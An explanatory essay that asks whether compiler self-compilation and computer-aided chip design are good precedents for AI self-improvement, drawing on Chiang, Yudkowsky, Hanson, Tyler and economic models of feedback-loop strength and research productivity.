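# Where compiler and chip-design bootstrapping breaks down as an analogy for AI self-improvement

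## The two precedents and the arguments drawn from them

In computing, bootstrapping means using a tool to build or improve its next version. Programmers have done this for decades with compilers, the programs that turn human-written code into something a machine can run. Engineers have done it with chips, designing each generation on computers that contain earlier ones. Neither practice set off a runaway process in which the tools improved themselves ever faster. People who argue about whether AI could set off such a process often cite one of these two cases, and they have drawn opposite lessons from them.

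### Compilers and chip-design software

A processor runs only machine code, which consists of long sequences of numbers that stand for very small steps, such as adding two values or fetching one from memory. Programmers almost always write source code in a language people can read, such as C, and a compiler translates it into machine code. Most compilers also optimise, which means they look for machine code that takes less time or memory. The optimised code must still give the same results.

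A compiler is itself a program, and its source code can be written in the language it translates. Another compiler has to translate the first version, but after that the compiler can translate its own source code, and programmers can use each version to build the next. The science-fiction writer Ted Chiang dates this technique to the 1960s in his *New Yorker* essay *Why Computers Won't Make Themselves Smarter* (2021). When a compiler compiles itself, the new compiler does what its programmers wrote into the source code, including any better way to optimise. This can make the compiler run faster, but compiling the same source code again only produces another copy, and Chiang bases his argument on this limit.

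Chip design takes more steps to get from description to product, and the software used for them is called electronic design automation (EDA). Engineers start by specifying what the chip must do, how fast, and on how much power. They then describe its behaviour in a hardware description language, usually Verilog or VHDL, which resembles source code. Simulation software runs that description to check whether the chip would compute the right results. A synthesis program, the closest equivalent to a compiler, translates the description into a network of logic gates, the small circuits that perform operations such as AND and NOT. Placement software gives each gate a position on the silicon, and routing software draws the wires between them. Other programs check that signals arrive in time and that every shape follows the factory's rules. The factory makes the chip from the finished layout, a set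 of geometric patterns for the chip's layers.

All of this software runs on chips that earlier rounds of the same process produced, so each round's output helps with the next. In the traditional workflow, people still decide what the chip is for, how to divide it into parts and which trade-offs to accept.

### What it means for AI to improve AI

A current AI model consists of a very large set of numbers, called parameters, and the code that runs them. A training program gives the model data, mostly text in the case of a language model, measures how far its output is from the target, and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this an enormous number of times. Developers write the training program but don't write the parameters themselves. The model's quality depends on the algorithms (the design of the model and the training procedure), the training compute (the amount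 of calculation used in training) and the data. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) measures progress in algorithms by how little training compute is needed to reach a given level of capability. By one simple version of this measure, the compute needed to train a model to predict text as well as GPT-2, a 2019 language model, fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. Developers find such savings largely by training models with and without a change and comparing the results. These experiments require computing power in addition to that used for the final training run.

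"AI improving AI" means that AI models do some of the ordinary work of developing later models. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) divides this work into engineering (writing the code, setting up the infrastructure and overseeing the training) and research (deciding what experiments to run, interpreting the results and choosing what to try next). Anthropic says its models already do a growing share of it. A model doing this work does not have to change its own parameters while it runs. It can work on the code, data and experiments that go into a later model, much as a programmer works on the source code of the next compiler.

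In 1965, before any of these methods existed, the mathematician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. He reasoned that because designing machines is one of those activities, "an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines", and an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow.

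The process is now usually called recursive self-improvement, but writers use the term in confusingly different senses. In the broadest sense, a technology contributes to its own improvement. Compilers and chip-design tools qualify, but as Cunningham and colleagues remark, this could apply to almost any technology since the dawn of humanity. Anthropic reserves the term for an AI system that can design and develop its own successor with full autonomy, and says that AI has not reached that point. Neither compiler nor chip-design bootstrapping came close to it. In *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, the computer scientist Yampolskiy (2015) requires the system to get "better at getting better", and does not count more memory or a faster processor from a supplier. In the sense most useful for comparing AI with compilers, which is close to Yampolskiy's,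 AI systems improve AI systems, including their ability to make further improvements. This sense leaves open how much of the work people still do.

None of these definitions settles whether improvement speeds up. Cunningham and colleagues use a separate term, self-sustaining acceleration, for the case where AI systems are enough to keep progress accelerating without any growth in outside inputs such as human labour and training compute. In their models, this means the growth rate rises as the technology gets better, so steady exponential growth doesn't qualify. Full automation of AI research might not qualify either, because ideas can become harder to find and some other input can run short. The machine's abilities alone therefore don't justify Good's "unquestionably". The paper reserves "intelligence explosion" for a stricter case, in which capabilities go to infinity in finite time. The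 claim that the compiler loop never "ran away" is most sensibly read as saying that it never reached self-sustaining acceleration.

### Three arguments from the same history

The argument from precedent goes like this:

1. Compilers have long compiled themselves, and computers have long helped to design computers. Neither loop ran away.
2. AI that improves AI is a loop of the same kind.
3. Loops of the same kind turn out the same way.
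4. Therefore AI that improves AI will not run away either.

Chiang comes nearest to holding it. He grants that compilers are very different from AI programs, but calls them "a useful precedent" because they are programs that generate other programs, often with optimisation as a priority. The numbered version adds chip-design software, which his essay does not mention. His conclusion is also more modest than line 4. He denies that Good's definition gives a good reason to expect an intelligence explosion, and likens it to St Anselm's attempt to prove God's existence from the definition of God. But he says that nothing he has written proves such an explosion impossible, and he doubts that anyone could prove it. He also has grounds besides compilers, such as the fact that people with very high IQs have not found out how to raise anybody else's.

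*Self-improving AI* (Hall, 2007) describes an older, related argument that does not involve compilers. It had a fairly strong following among AI researchers and cognitive scientists, who held that a machine that improves itself without limit is a mistaken notion, which they called the "bootstrap fallacy". Their evidence was that, for half a century, learning programs meant to improve themselves had stalled at a disappointingly low level. Hall disagreed, because the scientific community as a whole seemed to him to learn without any upper bound, and he thought a machine with human-level intelligence could be the basis for one that emulates that community.

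The continuity argument starts from much the same facts:

1. People already depend on computers to design, build and program computers, and the machines' share of that work has been growing for decades.
2. AI systems that do AI research enlarge the share further.
3. A larger share of the same work is a change of degree.
4. Therefore AI self-improvement continues an old process, and no sharp break marks its beginning.

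Its clearest advocate is Tim Tyler, who pressed the point in blog discussions with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of advanced AI, in late 2008. In *The Intelligence Explosion Is Happening Now*, Tyler argues that nobody could design a modern processor without computers, and that software already compiles programs, tests them, finds errors in them and refactors them (tidies their structure without changing what they do). He says machines will take over more such tasks, one domain at a time. He anticipates the reply that humans still do the designing and that human intelligence has not changed, and calls it a fallacy. On his account, the designers are networks of people working with machines, and both the networks and the machines keep improving.

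Tyler and Chiang draw nearly opposite conclusions from the old loops. Chiang sees no explosion coming, while Tyler thinks one has been under way for millions of years, since the evolution of larger brains. They differ partly in how they use words. Tyler defines an explosion as exponential growth due to a chain reaction, and such growth at a steady rate would not count as self-sustaining acceleration for Cunningham and colleagues. Chiang accepts that civilisation as a whole improves itself recursively, since people use old tools to invent better ones, but he prefers to call this a technological explosion and insists that people drive it.

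Eric Drexler, best known for his work on nanotechnology, holds a view close to the continuity argument. In *The Reality of Recursive Improvement* he writes that AI already improves AI through thousands of separate tools that researchers direct. One of his examples is automatic differentiation, software that works out how a training program should adjust each parameter. Researchers used to derive the formulas for this by hand for each family of models. Drexler expects capabilities to accumulate gradually, with no single system rewriting itself. But his evidence comes from the tools of AI research, not from compilers or the use of computers to design computers. He also expects the automation of research tasks to become comprehensive, and says that removing every bottleneck would amount to a revolution. He therefore supports Tyler's account of how the process has begun more clearly than Tyler's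 claim that it will be undramatic.

Yudkowsky's reply supplies the third argument, from the changed designer:

1. The earlier loops improved the tools that designers use. The designers' own minds stayed as they were.
2. The designers' ability to do research governs how fast improvements arrive.
3. When AI systems do the research, each round can improve the researcher as well.
4. Therefore the history of the earlier loops says little about what AI will do.

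Yudkowsky wrote *Sustained Strong Recursion* (2008) in reply to people who called Moore's Law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, already recursive because chip engineers use computers. He named Tyler as their representative. A comment under the post, evidently Tyler's, disowned the wording but gladly accepted the claim that each generation of chips helps speed up work on the next. Yudkowsky contrasted this with a stronger loop, in which the engineers are themselves software running on the chips they design: "Intel's engineers running on computers is not like Intel's engineers using computers." He called this scenario unrealistic, and it left out what he considered the interesting part, because it gave the engineers faster minds but not better ones.

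Yampolskiy makes a similar distinction. He writes that computer scientists do use better and better software to build better and better AI, but the scientists themselves remain unenhanced, so this is at most "indirect" recursive improvement. In direct recursive improvement, the system is responsible for all the modifications.

The changed-designer argument removes a reason to expect calm, but it does not imply a runaway. Yudkowsky did predict a runaway for some systems, on further grounds. According to a summary of his 1 December 2008 post *Recursive Self-Improvement*, he expected that a capable process turned on itself would either stall or take off, with human-scale progress very unlikely. But in the comments on *Sustained Strong Recursion*, he wrote that most AIs would not take off, and that a recursive process can stay at a bottleneck for a very long time if its output is flat.

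### What the precedents would have to share with AI

An analogy is useful evidence when the two cases share whatever caused the outcome, and a similar outward form is not enough. For example, a campfire on bare rock dies down by morning because it runs out of wood. From this, a camper can infer a good deal about the next fire on bare rock but very little about a fire in dry grass, although both spread by their own heat.

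Compilers, chip-design tools and AI research are alike in that the output of one round is an input to the next. This likeness is not enough for the argument from precedent, which also needs an explanation of why the first two loops did not lead to runaway improvement and a reason to think the same explanation applies to AI. The changed-designer argument also needs support, because the difference Yudkowsky points to matters only if unchanged human minds were what held the earlier loops back. Tyler likewise has to show that whatever set the pace when machines did a tenth of the work would still set it if they did nearly all of it.

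Several things could have limited these loops, and they have different implications for AI. Human thought may have been the slow step, in which case the limit would weaken as AI takes over the thinking. Programmers may have decided in advance what counted as a better compiler, so that the loop could improve nothing else; AI research would face the same limit wherever developers score it against a fixed test. The pace may instead have depended on the work of checking that a new design works, or on the time and money needed to build a chip factory. Having a machine as the designer would not by itself remove either constraint. The two precedents may also have had different limits. Manufacturing cannot have stopped the compiler loop, because programmers can rebuild a compiler in minutes or hours without a factory.

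## How strongly compilers and chip tools feed back into their own improvement

### Why there is no CompilerThree

In *Why Computers Won't Make Themselves Smarter*, Chiang uses an example to show why a compiler gains only once from compiling itself. A programmer is unhappy with her C compiler, CompilerZero, because it runs slowly and produces slow programs. She writes a better compiler in C, one that generates more efficient machine code, and compiles it with CompilerZero to get CompilerOne.

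CompilerOne produces fast programs because its source code contains the new optimisations, but it runs slowly itself because CompilerZero generated its machine code. The programmer can fix this by using CompilerOne to compile its own source code. The result, CompilerTwo, produces fast programs and also runs fast.

| Compiler | Its source code | What translated it | How fast it runs | How fast its programs run |
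|---|---|---|---|---|
| CompilerZero | old | an earlier compiler | slow | slow |
| CompilerOne | new | CompilerZero | slow | fast |
| CompilerTwo | new | CompilerOne | fast | fast |
| Next attempt | new | CompilerTwo | fast | fast |

Compiling the same source code with CompilerTwo yields another copy of CompilerTwo. A compiler's own speed depends on the compiler that translated it, whereas the quality of the machine code it produces depends on its source code. CompilerOne and CompilerTwo come from the same source code, so they turn any given program into the same machine code, but CompilerTwo finishes sooner. To get a CompilerThree, somebody has to write new source code. Chiang says the gap between a CompilerZero and a CompilerTwo can be much bigger now than it was in the 1960s, and he credits human programmers with all of that progress.

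Chiang also explains that the more someone knows about a program's purpose, the better they can optimise it, which is why people can sometimes write stretches of machine code by hand that beat the compiler's version. The compilers that optimise best are those for domain-specific languages, which serve one narrow kind of program. His example is Halide, a language for image processing, whose compiler can match or beat a human programmer. But Halide lacks features needed to write a compiler, so its compiler can't compile itself. On Chiang's account, then, some of the best optimisers can't be used to improve themselves, and the general-purpose compilers that can be used this way have trouble matching people.

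Yudkowsky had given a more general reason in a blog post of 25 November 2008. Optimised code must give the same results as the original, even when the program being optimised is itself a compiler. A compiler's results are machine code, so its choice of optimisations is part of the behaviour that must stay the same. A compiler that gave itself better optimisations would break this rule. It also couldn't distinguish a good change of behaviour from a bad one, because it has no representation of what the program is for.

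### A compiler that finds more when it runs faster

Yudkowsky then raised an exception to his own argument. A compiler might have so many possible optimisations to search through that it normally runs out of time and uses whatever it has found so far. If it ran faster, it would search more of them in the same time and produce better code, including better code for itself. A second round of self-compilation would therefore give a different result from the first.

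Suppose the first round makes the compiler 20 percent faster, and suppose the gain is always proportional to the amount of searching the compiler gets done. (Yudkowsky calls this second assumption unrealistic.) If the original speed is 1, the speed after one round is 1.2. The compiler now does 1.2 times as much searching, so it finds optimisations worth 24 percent, and the speed becomes 1.24. With 1.24 times as much searching it reaches 1.248. Each round adds only a fifth of what the round before it added, and the speeds approach a limit:

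1 + 0.2 + 0.2² + 0.2³ + … = 1 / (1 − 0.2) = 1.25

However often the compiler compiles itself, it never becomes more than 25 percent faster than it was at the start.

The same sum works for other starting gains. A first-round gain of 50 percent limits the compiler to twice its original speed, and a gain of 90 percent limits it to ten times. The limit disappears only at 100 percent. Real compilers probably do worse than the formula, because a sensible search finds the big savings early and has less to find with the extra time. One reader of Yudkowsky's post mentioned profile-guided optimisation, a related technique in Microsoft's C++ compilers that uses data from runs of a program to choose optimisations. The reader considered the speedups worthwhile but modest.

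Compilers also feed back into their own improvement by a slower route, through the people who write them. A faster compiler saves these people waiting time, which they can spend on the next version. Suppose, for illustration, that they spend a tenth of their working day waiting for programs to compile. Even a compiler that took no time at all would let them get only about 11 percent more done. Unlike plain self-compilation, this loop can repeat with every version, but the gains shrink each time because there is less waiting left to remove.

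### One bond and compound interest

*Sustained Strong Recursion* uses a story about money to distinguish the gains that happen once from those that can repeat. A man earns $100,000 a year and spends all of it. He then buys a $10,000 bond that pays $500 a year, and he spends the $500 too. His income rises to $100,500 a year and stays there. He has used past earnings to raise his earning power, which sounds like recursion, but the increase leads to no further increases. Yudkowsky compares the self-optimising compiler to this single bond.

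The man could instead buy a $100 bond every year. At the same 5 percent interest, each bond would add $5 to his yearly income. But he would invest the same amount however much he earned, so a higher income would not make his income grow any faster. If he invested 0.1 percent of everything he earned, a higher income would let him buy more bonds, which would raise his income further. Yudkowsky accepts this as a sustained loop, though an extremely weak one, because at 5 percent interest the man's income would take nearly 14,000 years to double. Yudkowsky's example of a strong loop is an investor who starts with $100,000 in bonds and reinvests 80 percent of the interest. The holding then grows by 4 percent a year and doubles in under 18 years.

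Yudkowsky's test for telling such cases apart is to change the total from outside and see whether the rate of improvement changes. Suppose an investor receives an unexpected $10,000. Someone who buys one $100 bond each year continues to do just that. Someone who invests 0.1 percent of the money buys $10 worth of bonds and earns an extra 50 cents a year in interest. Someone who invests half of it buys $5,000 worth and earns an extra $250 a year. He thought that EURISKO, an early self-modifying program, also made improvements that yielded further improvement, but at a rather low rate.

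Computers have improved for decades, and so have the chips that engineers design on them, but something else, such as growing research budgets, could have caused both improvements. This test would change only the computers, so it would show how much they contribute to better chips.

Robin Hanson, the economist who was debating Yudkowsky on the blog at the time, objected that growth factors can reinforce one another in a loop without making growth accelerate. The investor who reinvests 80 percent of her interest, for example, earns the same 4 percent every year. Hanson also asked where Yudkowsky would draw the line between a "tremendous" effect and a "fractional" one, which the bond example doesn't settle.

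### Intel's engineers with older or newer computers

Yudkowsky applied his test to the chip maker Intel. He asked how much slower the next generation of chips would arrive if Intel's engineers in 2008 could use only the sort of computers available in 1998. He also asked how much sooner the next doubling would come if they had computers from 2018 in sealed boxes, so that they could use the speed but learn nothing from the design.

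Yudkowsky guessed that if the normal doubling time was 18 months, it would fall to 17 months if Intel's engineers had computers from 2018 and rise to 19 if they had computers from 1998. A ten-year difference should matter enormously if the engineers' computers set the pace, but he thought it would be badly wrong to expect doublings every 1.8 months with the newer machines. He reasoned that Intel probably spent little on computers compared with salaries and factories, so computing power was unlikely to limit its research.

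If computing power doubles every 18 months, it grows about 100-fold in ten years. Cutting the doubling time from 18 months to 17 raises the pace by about 6 percent. His guess therefore implies that a hundredfold change in the engineers' computers changes the pace of progress by about 6 percent, or roughly 0.01 percent for each 1 percent of extra computing power. Economists call this ratio an elasticity, the percentage change in an output caused by a 1 percent change in one input, with the other inputs held fixed.

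Yudkowsky had never worked at Intel and invited correction from anyone who had. Jed Harris, who had spent two of his years there in process engineering (developing the manufacturing methods), replied in the comments on *Sustained Strong Recursion* that more computing power does lead to faster progress, and that the relationship is probably close to linear. One of his examples was finding critical paths, the slow chains of circuitry that limit the speed of a whole chip. Engineers find them by simulating the physics of the chip, and the better the simulation, the less safety margin they have to leave. The available computing power usually limited the quality of the simulation.

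When Yudkowsky asked for a rough magnitude, Harris found the comparison awkward and preferred to imagine an Intel whose computers were always ten years ahead or behind. With the same designers and the same tolerance for bugs, he thought design cycles would speed up nearly in proportion to computing power, so they could run hundreds of times faster. He noted in support that design cycles had stayed about the same length while chips had become hundreds of times more complex, with the extra computing power going into handling that complexity.

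Process development determines how small the features on a chip can be, and therefore how many transistors fit. Harris said that much of this work consists of physical experiments that faster computers would not speed up. He had never been a process designer, and he assumed, "very conservatively", that computing power had no effect on process development at all. Under that assumption, faster computers would not directly put more transistors on a chip, and Intel would have little reason to redesign much the same chip hundreds of times as often. Harris expected Intel to try more radical designs instead, to get more out of the transistors it had. With far less computing power, its designs would have had to be extremely conservative.

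Both men were guessing without measurements, and about different things. Yudkowsky estimated the doubling time in Moore's Law, while Harris's firmest estimate was for the length of a design cycle. Moore's Law strictly refers to the number of transistors on a chip, and by that definition the engineers' computers make no difference to the doubling time in Harris's conservative case. That is an even smaller effect than Yudkowsky allowed. But Harris thought faster computers would probably help process development too. He wrote that if they helped it in proportion, the whole curve would become steeper, though he called this a very big "if".

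Yudkowsky had suggested that engineers stuck with old machines would simply link many of them together. Harris replied that software that runs well on large numbers of processors is hard to write and harder to change. Yet the speed of single processors had already levelled off by then, and Moore's Law had continued. Harris explained that programmers had learned to get nearly proportional speedups from dozens of processors, and in many cases from hundreds. Another commenter objected that if extra processors work that well and computing power is the bottleneck, Intel could have bought more of them and pulled ahead of Moore's Law. Particular design steps may still have to wait for simulations, but the objection is a good argument against the idea that computing power set the pace for the industry as a whole.

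Tyler thought Yudkowsky had done "the wrong sum". In a comment that is evidently his, he argues that Intel's chips have only minor direct effects on work inside Intel. Most of their effect on Intel comes through people outside the company who use them to write design software, build other computer components or publish things that Intel's employees read. Testing that claim would require taking newer computers away from everybody. The result might well be larger than a month either way, but nobody in the discussion estimated it.

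### When a loop accelerates

A single number is enough to answer Hanson's question about where to draw the line. Cunningham and colleagues take it from economist Charles Jones's 1995 model of innovation. In the model, the rate at which a technology improves depends on the amount of research labour and the level the technology has already reached. A higher level can make the next improvement easier, because researchers have better tools and more knowledge to build on, or harder, because they have already found the easy improvements.

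The net result of these effects is the loop strength. It is the percentage by which the rate of improvement rises when the level rises by 1 percent and outside inputs stay the same. If A is the level and s the loop strength, and s stays constant, then

improvement per year = c × A^s

where c stands for everything outside the loop, including the number of researchers. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate, c × A^(s − 1). Whether growth speeds up or slows down therefore depends on whether s is above or below one:

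- Below one, the growth rate falls as the technology gets better. Cunningham and colleagues describe this as "fizzling out", although the technology does keep improving.
- At exactly one, the growth rate stays constant, which means steady exponential growth.
- Above one, the growth rate rises as the technology gets better. This is self-sustaining acceleration.

Three hypothetical technologies show how much this matters. Each starts at level 1 and initially grows by 10 percent a year, with a fixed number of researchers.

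| Loop strength | Growth rate at level 1 | Growth rate at level 100 | Years from level 1 to level 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10% a year | 1% a year | 180 |
| 1 | 10% a year | 10% a year | 46 |
| 1.5 | 10% a year | 100% a year | 18 |

With a loop strength of 1.5, the formula gives an infinite level after 20 years. No real technology could reach that level, and Cunningham and colleagues don't assume that loop strength stays constant. It can stay above one for a while and then drop below one when some input runs short, which produces a growth spurt.

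Yudkowsky's weak investor, who invests 0.1 percent of his income, and his strong investor, who reinvests 80 percent of her interest, both have a loop strength of exactly one, because in each case a 1 percent higher level means 1 percent more growth in dollars. They differ in c, so the weak investor waits about 14,000 years for a doubling and the strong investor less than 18. The man with the yearly $100 bond has a loop strength of zero. The searching compiler has a loop strength below zero, since each gain in speed makes the next gain smaller.

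### Why Moore's Law needed more and more researchers

The steady exponential growth of Moore's Law would imply a loop strength of one if the number of researchers had stayed fixed, as the table assumes, but the chip industry kept adding researchers. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, calculated that doubling the density of transistors now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. They found the same pattern across a range of industries, products and firms: research effort rises substantially while each researcher achieves less, and the increase in effort keeps growth exponential.

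With a fixed staff, growth in the invented technology with a loop strength of 0.5 falls from 10 percent a year at level 1 to 1 percent at level 100. If the rate of improvement is proportional to the number of researchers, having ten times as many at level 100 brings growth back to 10 percent. An industry that hires at the right pace will therefore grow by 10 percent every year, with the same growth curve as a technology with a loop strength of one and a fixed staff. Steady exponential growth is therefore weak evidence about loop strength unless one also knows how the inputs changed.

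The published figures allow a rough estimate for chips. The Register's *Boffins fear we might be running out of ideas* (2017), which covered an earlier version of the paper, reported that research productivity in the semiconductor industry was falling by about 6.8 percent a year. Research effort had to grow at about that rate to compensate. Density was doubling every two years, which is a continuous growth rate of about 35 percent a year. If growth is steady and twice as many researchers make twice as much progress, loop strength is one minus 6.8/35, or about 0.8. If twice as many researchers make less than twice as much progress, for example because they duplicate each other's work, the figure is closer to one.

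Cunningham and colleagues describe the elasticity in traditional industries, from agriculture to semiconductors, as "well below 1". The figure for chip density, 0.8, is closer to 1 than that phrase suggests, but it still makes a large difference over several decades. On the same assumption about researchers, a staff as large as the one that doubled density in two years in the early 1970s would now need more than 36 years to double it.

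This estimate also makes the argument about Intel somewhat less important. The figures from Bloom and colleagues cover decades in which chip designers' computers improved enormously, so the 0.8 already includes whatever help the computers gave. The computers contributed about 0.01 of it if Yudkowsky was right, and more if Harris or Tyler was right, in which case the problems must have been getting harder faster than the total suggests. Either way, the feedback loop stayed below one, and the industry made up the difference by adding people.

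In the comments on *Sustained Strong Recursion*, Yudkowsky suggested that if computers mattered little to Intel's pace, Moore's Law needed some other explanation. Perhaps Intel spent only as much as it took to achieve a certain proportional improvement, which would fit the later findings on research effort. The money for the extra staff presumably came in large part from selling better chips, so the loop caused some of the growth in staff. Counting that route as part of the loop gives a loop strength above 0.8. Cunningham and colleagues count such routes in a later version of their model for AI, where more capable systems bring in money that pays for more computing power and data.

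Their basic model of AI has a more direct route. Better algorithms produce more capable AI systems, and more capable AI systems help to find better algorithms. To get the strength of this route, one multiplies the elasticities along it and adds the product to the direct effect that Jones's model already had:

loop strength = direct effect of algorithmic efficiency on further improvement + (effect of AI capability on improvement × effect of algorithmic efficiency on AI capability)

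Suppose, with invented numbers, that the direct effect is 0.6, that a 1 percent gain in algorithmic efficiency makes AI systems 0.5 percent more capable, and that a 1 percent gain in capability speeds up the search for better algorithms by 0.4 percent. The new route then adds 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2, and the total is 0.8, the same as for chips. If AI systems later take on more of the research, so that the 0.4 rises to 1, the route adds 0.5 and the total becomes 1.1. With outside inputs fixed, growth then speeds up instead of slowing down.

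This route has the same form as the one through Intel's computers, in which a product of the research becomes a tool for the research. They can differ only in how large the elasticities are when multiplied together. Tyler is therefore right that more automation can be a change of degree at every step. He may also be right that no sharp break marks the start of AI self-improvement, since a gradual rise in the total from 0.99 to 1.01 changes almost nothing in the first year. But he cannot infer that growth will go on behaving as it did before. The argument from precedent has a similar gap. Compilers and chips show that a loop can run for decades with a strength below one, but that strength can change with how much the product helps the research. Cunningham and colleagues report that studies of past progress in software and AI algorithms also put the loop's strength below one when they leave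 out AI's own contribution. Their own rough estimate includes that contribution and is still below one.

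## Whether the designers' unchanged minds held the earlier loops back

On the changed-designer argument, the chip loop stayed weak because the people in it stayed the same. The short version of the argument skips over the claim about causes, so it helps to write that in:

1. Compilers and chip-design tools took over some steps of the work and left the rest to people.
2. The tools barely changed how good people were at the steps that remained.
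3. This is why the loops did not accelerate.
4. An AI system's research ability is itself a product of AI research.
5. Therefore AI systems that do AI research lack the brake that held the earlier loops back.

Hardly anyone disputes line 1, and line 4 depends on what AI systems can do. In the 2008 debate, Yudkowsky and his critics argued mostly about line 2, whether tools change people's ability. They paid less attention to line 3, although it is weaker than line 2.

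### The level that technology has not rewritten

Yudkowsky made the most general version of the point about unchanged minds in a 2008 essay on the history of life. He distinguished whatever does the improving from whatever it improves. Natural selection produced cats, bees and beavers, but their genes hardly ever changed how natural selection itself works. The few exceptions, such as the origins of cells and sexual reproduction, mattered so much that biologists use them to divide the history of life.

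He described the human brain in a similar way. Science builds on earlier science, but the brains doing it have the same parts as those of the first farmers. He called the brain a "protected interpreter". An interpreter is a program that carries out the instructions in other programs, and those programs can't alter a protected one. He also compared progress so far to someone jumping from island to island, where good islands tend to lie near even better ones. Each jump brings new islands within reach without changing the jumper's legs.

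A self-improving AI would still have something fixed underneath it, at first its machine code and ultimately the laws of physics, but these layers don't do the designing. Yudkowsky's example is an AI asked to find a better method for storing and retrieving memories. If the AI itself uses the old method, it can switch to the new one and remember better, whereas an engineer who designs a better memory chip doesn't improve her own memory.

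Yudkowsky granted that writing and the scientific method had changed the course of history, but he thought their effect on the brain itself was shallow. To show how much the brain contributes, he suggested trying to tell chimpanzees to test their ideas by experiment. This is a fair point about brains, but it doesn't show that tools contribute little. A person with a normal human brain and no writing or mathematics couldn't design a processor either. When a result needs both, we can't sensibly divide the credit between them. The strength of the loop depends instead on how much more research people get done when their tools improve a little.

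### Engelbart's mouse and Newton's calculus

Douglas Engelbart set out to raise people's ability. In a 1962 report, *Augmenting Human Intellect*, he proposed improving people's tools, language and working methods together so that they could solve harder problems. His team invented the computer mouse and built a system of linked documents, and in 1968 he showed their work to about 1,000 computer professionals in San Francisco. He wanted the team to use its tools to build better tools.

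Hanson raised the case in the 2008 debate. Engelbart had seen earlier than almost anyone that computer tools could improve one another. He knew in some detail what they would look like, and he had a skilled team working on them for years. If tools that improve tools could ever lead to a runaway, Hanson suggested, the conditions for it were close to perfect. Yet Engelbart's group did not take over the world. (Hanson noted, to Engelbart's credit, that he had never suggested it might.)

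Yudkowsky answered that a computer might give its user a 10 percent advantage on various problems, including some about computers. He added that the computer still wouldn't help with a lot of the work, and that a mouse doesn't design better mice by itself. He thought things might have turned out very differently if every click of the mouse had raised Engelbart's IQ by one point.

The imaginary mouse raises its user's intelligence, which real tools left unchanged. As described, it isn't yet a loop, because a click adds one point however clever the user already is. It would become a loop if Engelbart used his added intelligence to build a mouse that added two points per click.

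Hanson found the figure of 10 percent hard to believe, especially for the work of making better computer tools. Yudkowsky replied that he meant it as a generous estimate of the gain in intelligence. He said computers helped far more with particular problems, such as integrals that have no exact solution, but the loop depended on the part of the gain that people could put back into making better tools. He doubted that computer science would be very far behind without the mouse, since some programmers still swore by Emacs, a text editor from the 1970s that works without one. Nobody in the discussion had a measurement. One reader guessed from his own time as an office worker that he and his colleagues were perhaps a third as productive as his grandparents' generation, because he and his colleagues used computers to produce many approximate answers and then picked one for political reasons.

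Hanson also asked why only changes to mental architecture should count as recursive. Many important innovations, he wrote, had let people deliberately change something they had previously inherited, and each made it easier to improve everything else. He added that the growth rate had nevertheless changed very rarely. If most of these innovations left the growth rate alone, gaining the ability to change the mind deliberately might do so too. Yudkowsky replied that past growth was a poor guide to a process with a new kind of feedback. He compared extrapolating from it to predicting how a bird will fly outside the atmosphere.

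Whether the mind deserves separate treatment depends on whether changes to it affect the pace of research more than other changes do, not on whether the process is called "recursive". Yudkowsky's best evidence that they do is again the comparison with chimpanzees. Human brains are only about three times as large as one would expect in a primate of human size, yet people can do vastly more than chimpanzees. But some of that difference comes from what people have passed on to one another, which Chiang emphasises.

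In *Why Computers Won't Make Themselves Smarter*, Chiang describes numerals and calculus as cognitive tools. Arabic numerals make multiplication and division easier than Roman ones do, but he wouldn't say they make their user smarter, just as a wrench doesn't make its owner stronger than someone with pliers. Newton must already have been very intelligent to invent calculus, and it mainly benefited the people who came after him, who could use it to solve new problems and devise more powerful mathematics. Chiang sees no reason to think that people born ten thousand years ago were less intelligent than people today. They had fewer cognitive tools, so he attributes self-improvement to civilisation rather than to individuals.

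Chiang and Yudkowsky therefore agree that human minds have stayed much the same, but disagree about what follows. The difficulty is partly that "ability" can mean what people can do unaided or what they can do with tools. Nobody designs a processor unaided, so an argument about the pace of research has to be about ability with tools. Tools have raised that ability enormously over human history. The claim in line 2 is more plausible when limited to a few decades of compilers and design software, and to the steps that this software left to people.

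Tyler objected even to this. He described a woman who photographs an IQ test with her phone, sends the pictures to a workshop in India that solves such tests, and hands in a very high score within twenty minutes. Another commenter complained that he was comparing one person with a team. A better reply was that on pattern puzzles whose answers aren't online, the workshop would probably do no better than guessing unless somebody there could solve them, in which case the test would measure that person instead. Tools and colleagues can get a hard step to whoever is best at it, but somebody still has to be able to do it.

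### Other reasons the loops did not accelerate

Even if the tools left people about as good as before at the remaining steps, it doesn't follow that this held the loops back. Yudkowsky's Intel test changed only the engineers' computers. We can run a similar test by changing only the engineers, or only the programmers, and asking how the pace of progress would have changed.

A compiler stops gaining from self-compilation because its output must do exactly what its source code specifies. Much cleverer programmers would not change this unless they wrote new source code, so the designers' unchanged minds do not explain why the gains stop.

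The designers' unchanged minds are a better explanation for the longer loop, in which programmers use one compiler to help them write the next. Cleverer programmers would presumably have made faster progress, but they would also have run out of improvements to make sooner. Every program has to do some minimum amount of work to get its result, and once a compiler's output is close to that minimum, there is little left to gain, however clever the programmer is. One commenter gave the example of Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, who proved that every communication channel has a maximum rate of error-free transmission, which no amount of intelligence can exceed.

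Chips kept improving at a steady pace while the research staff grew about eighteenfold, and the industry would hardly have paid for so many researchers if human thought hadn't been a constraint. But the same figures imply that the problems were getting harder, which would slow down any researcher, human or not. Process development also depends on physical experiments, which take time no matter who plans them. Investment may have mattered too. If Intel aimed only for a certain rate of improvement, as Yudkowsky suggested, then with cleverer engineers it might have hired fewer people instead of going faster.

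| Loop | What happened | What limited it | What cleverer people would have changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A compiler compiles its own source code | It stalled after one gain | The output must do what the source code specifies | Nothing, until they wrote new source code |
| Programmers write better compilers with existing ones | Slow progress over decades | Human work, and less and less left to gain | Earlier progress towards the same limits |
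| Engineers design chips on computers | Steady doubling with a growing staff | Harder problems, physical experiments, investment and human work | Faster design, with less effect on experiments |

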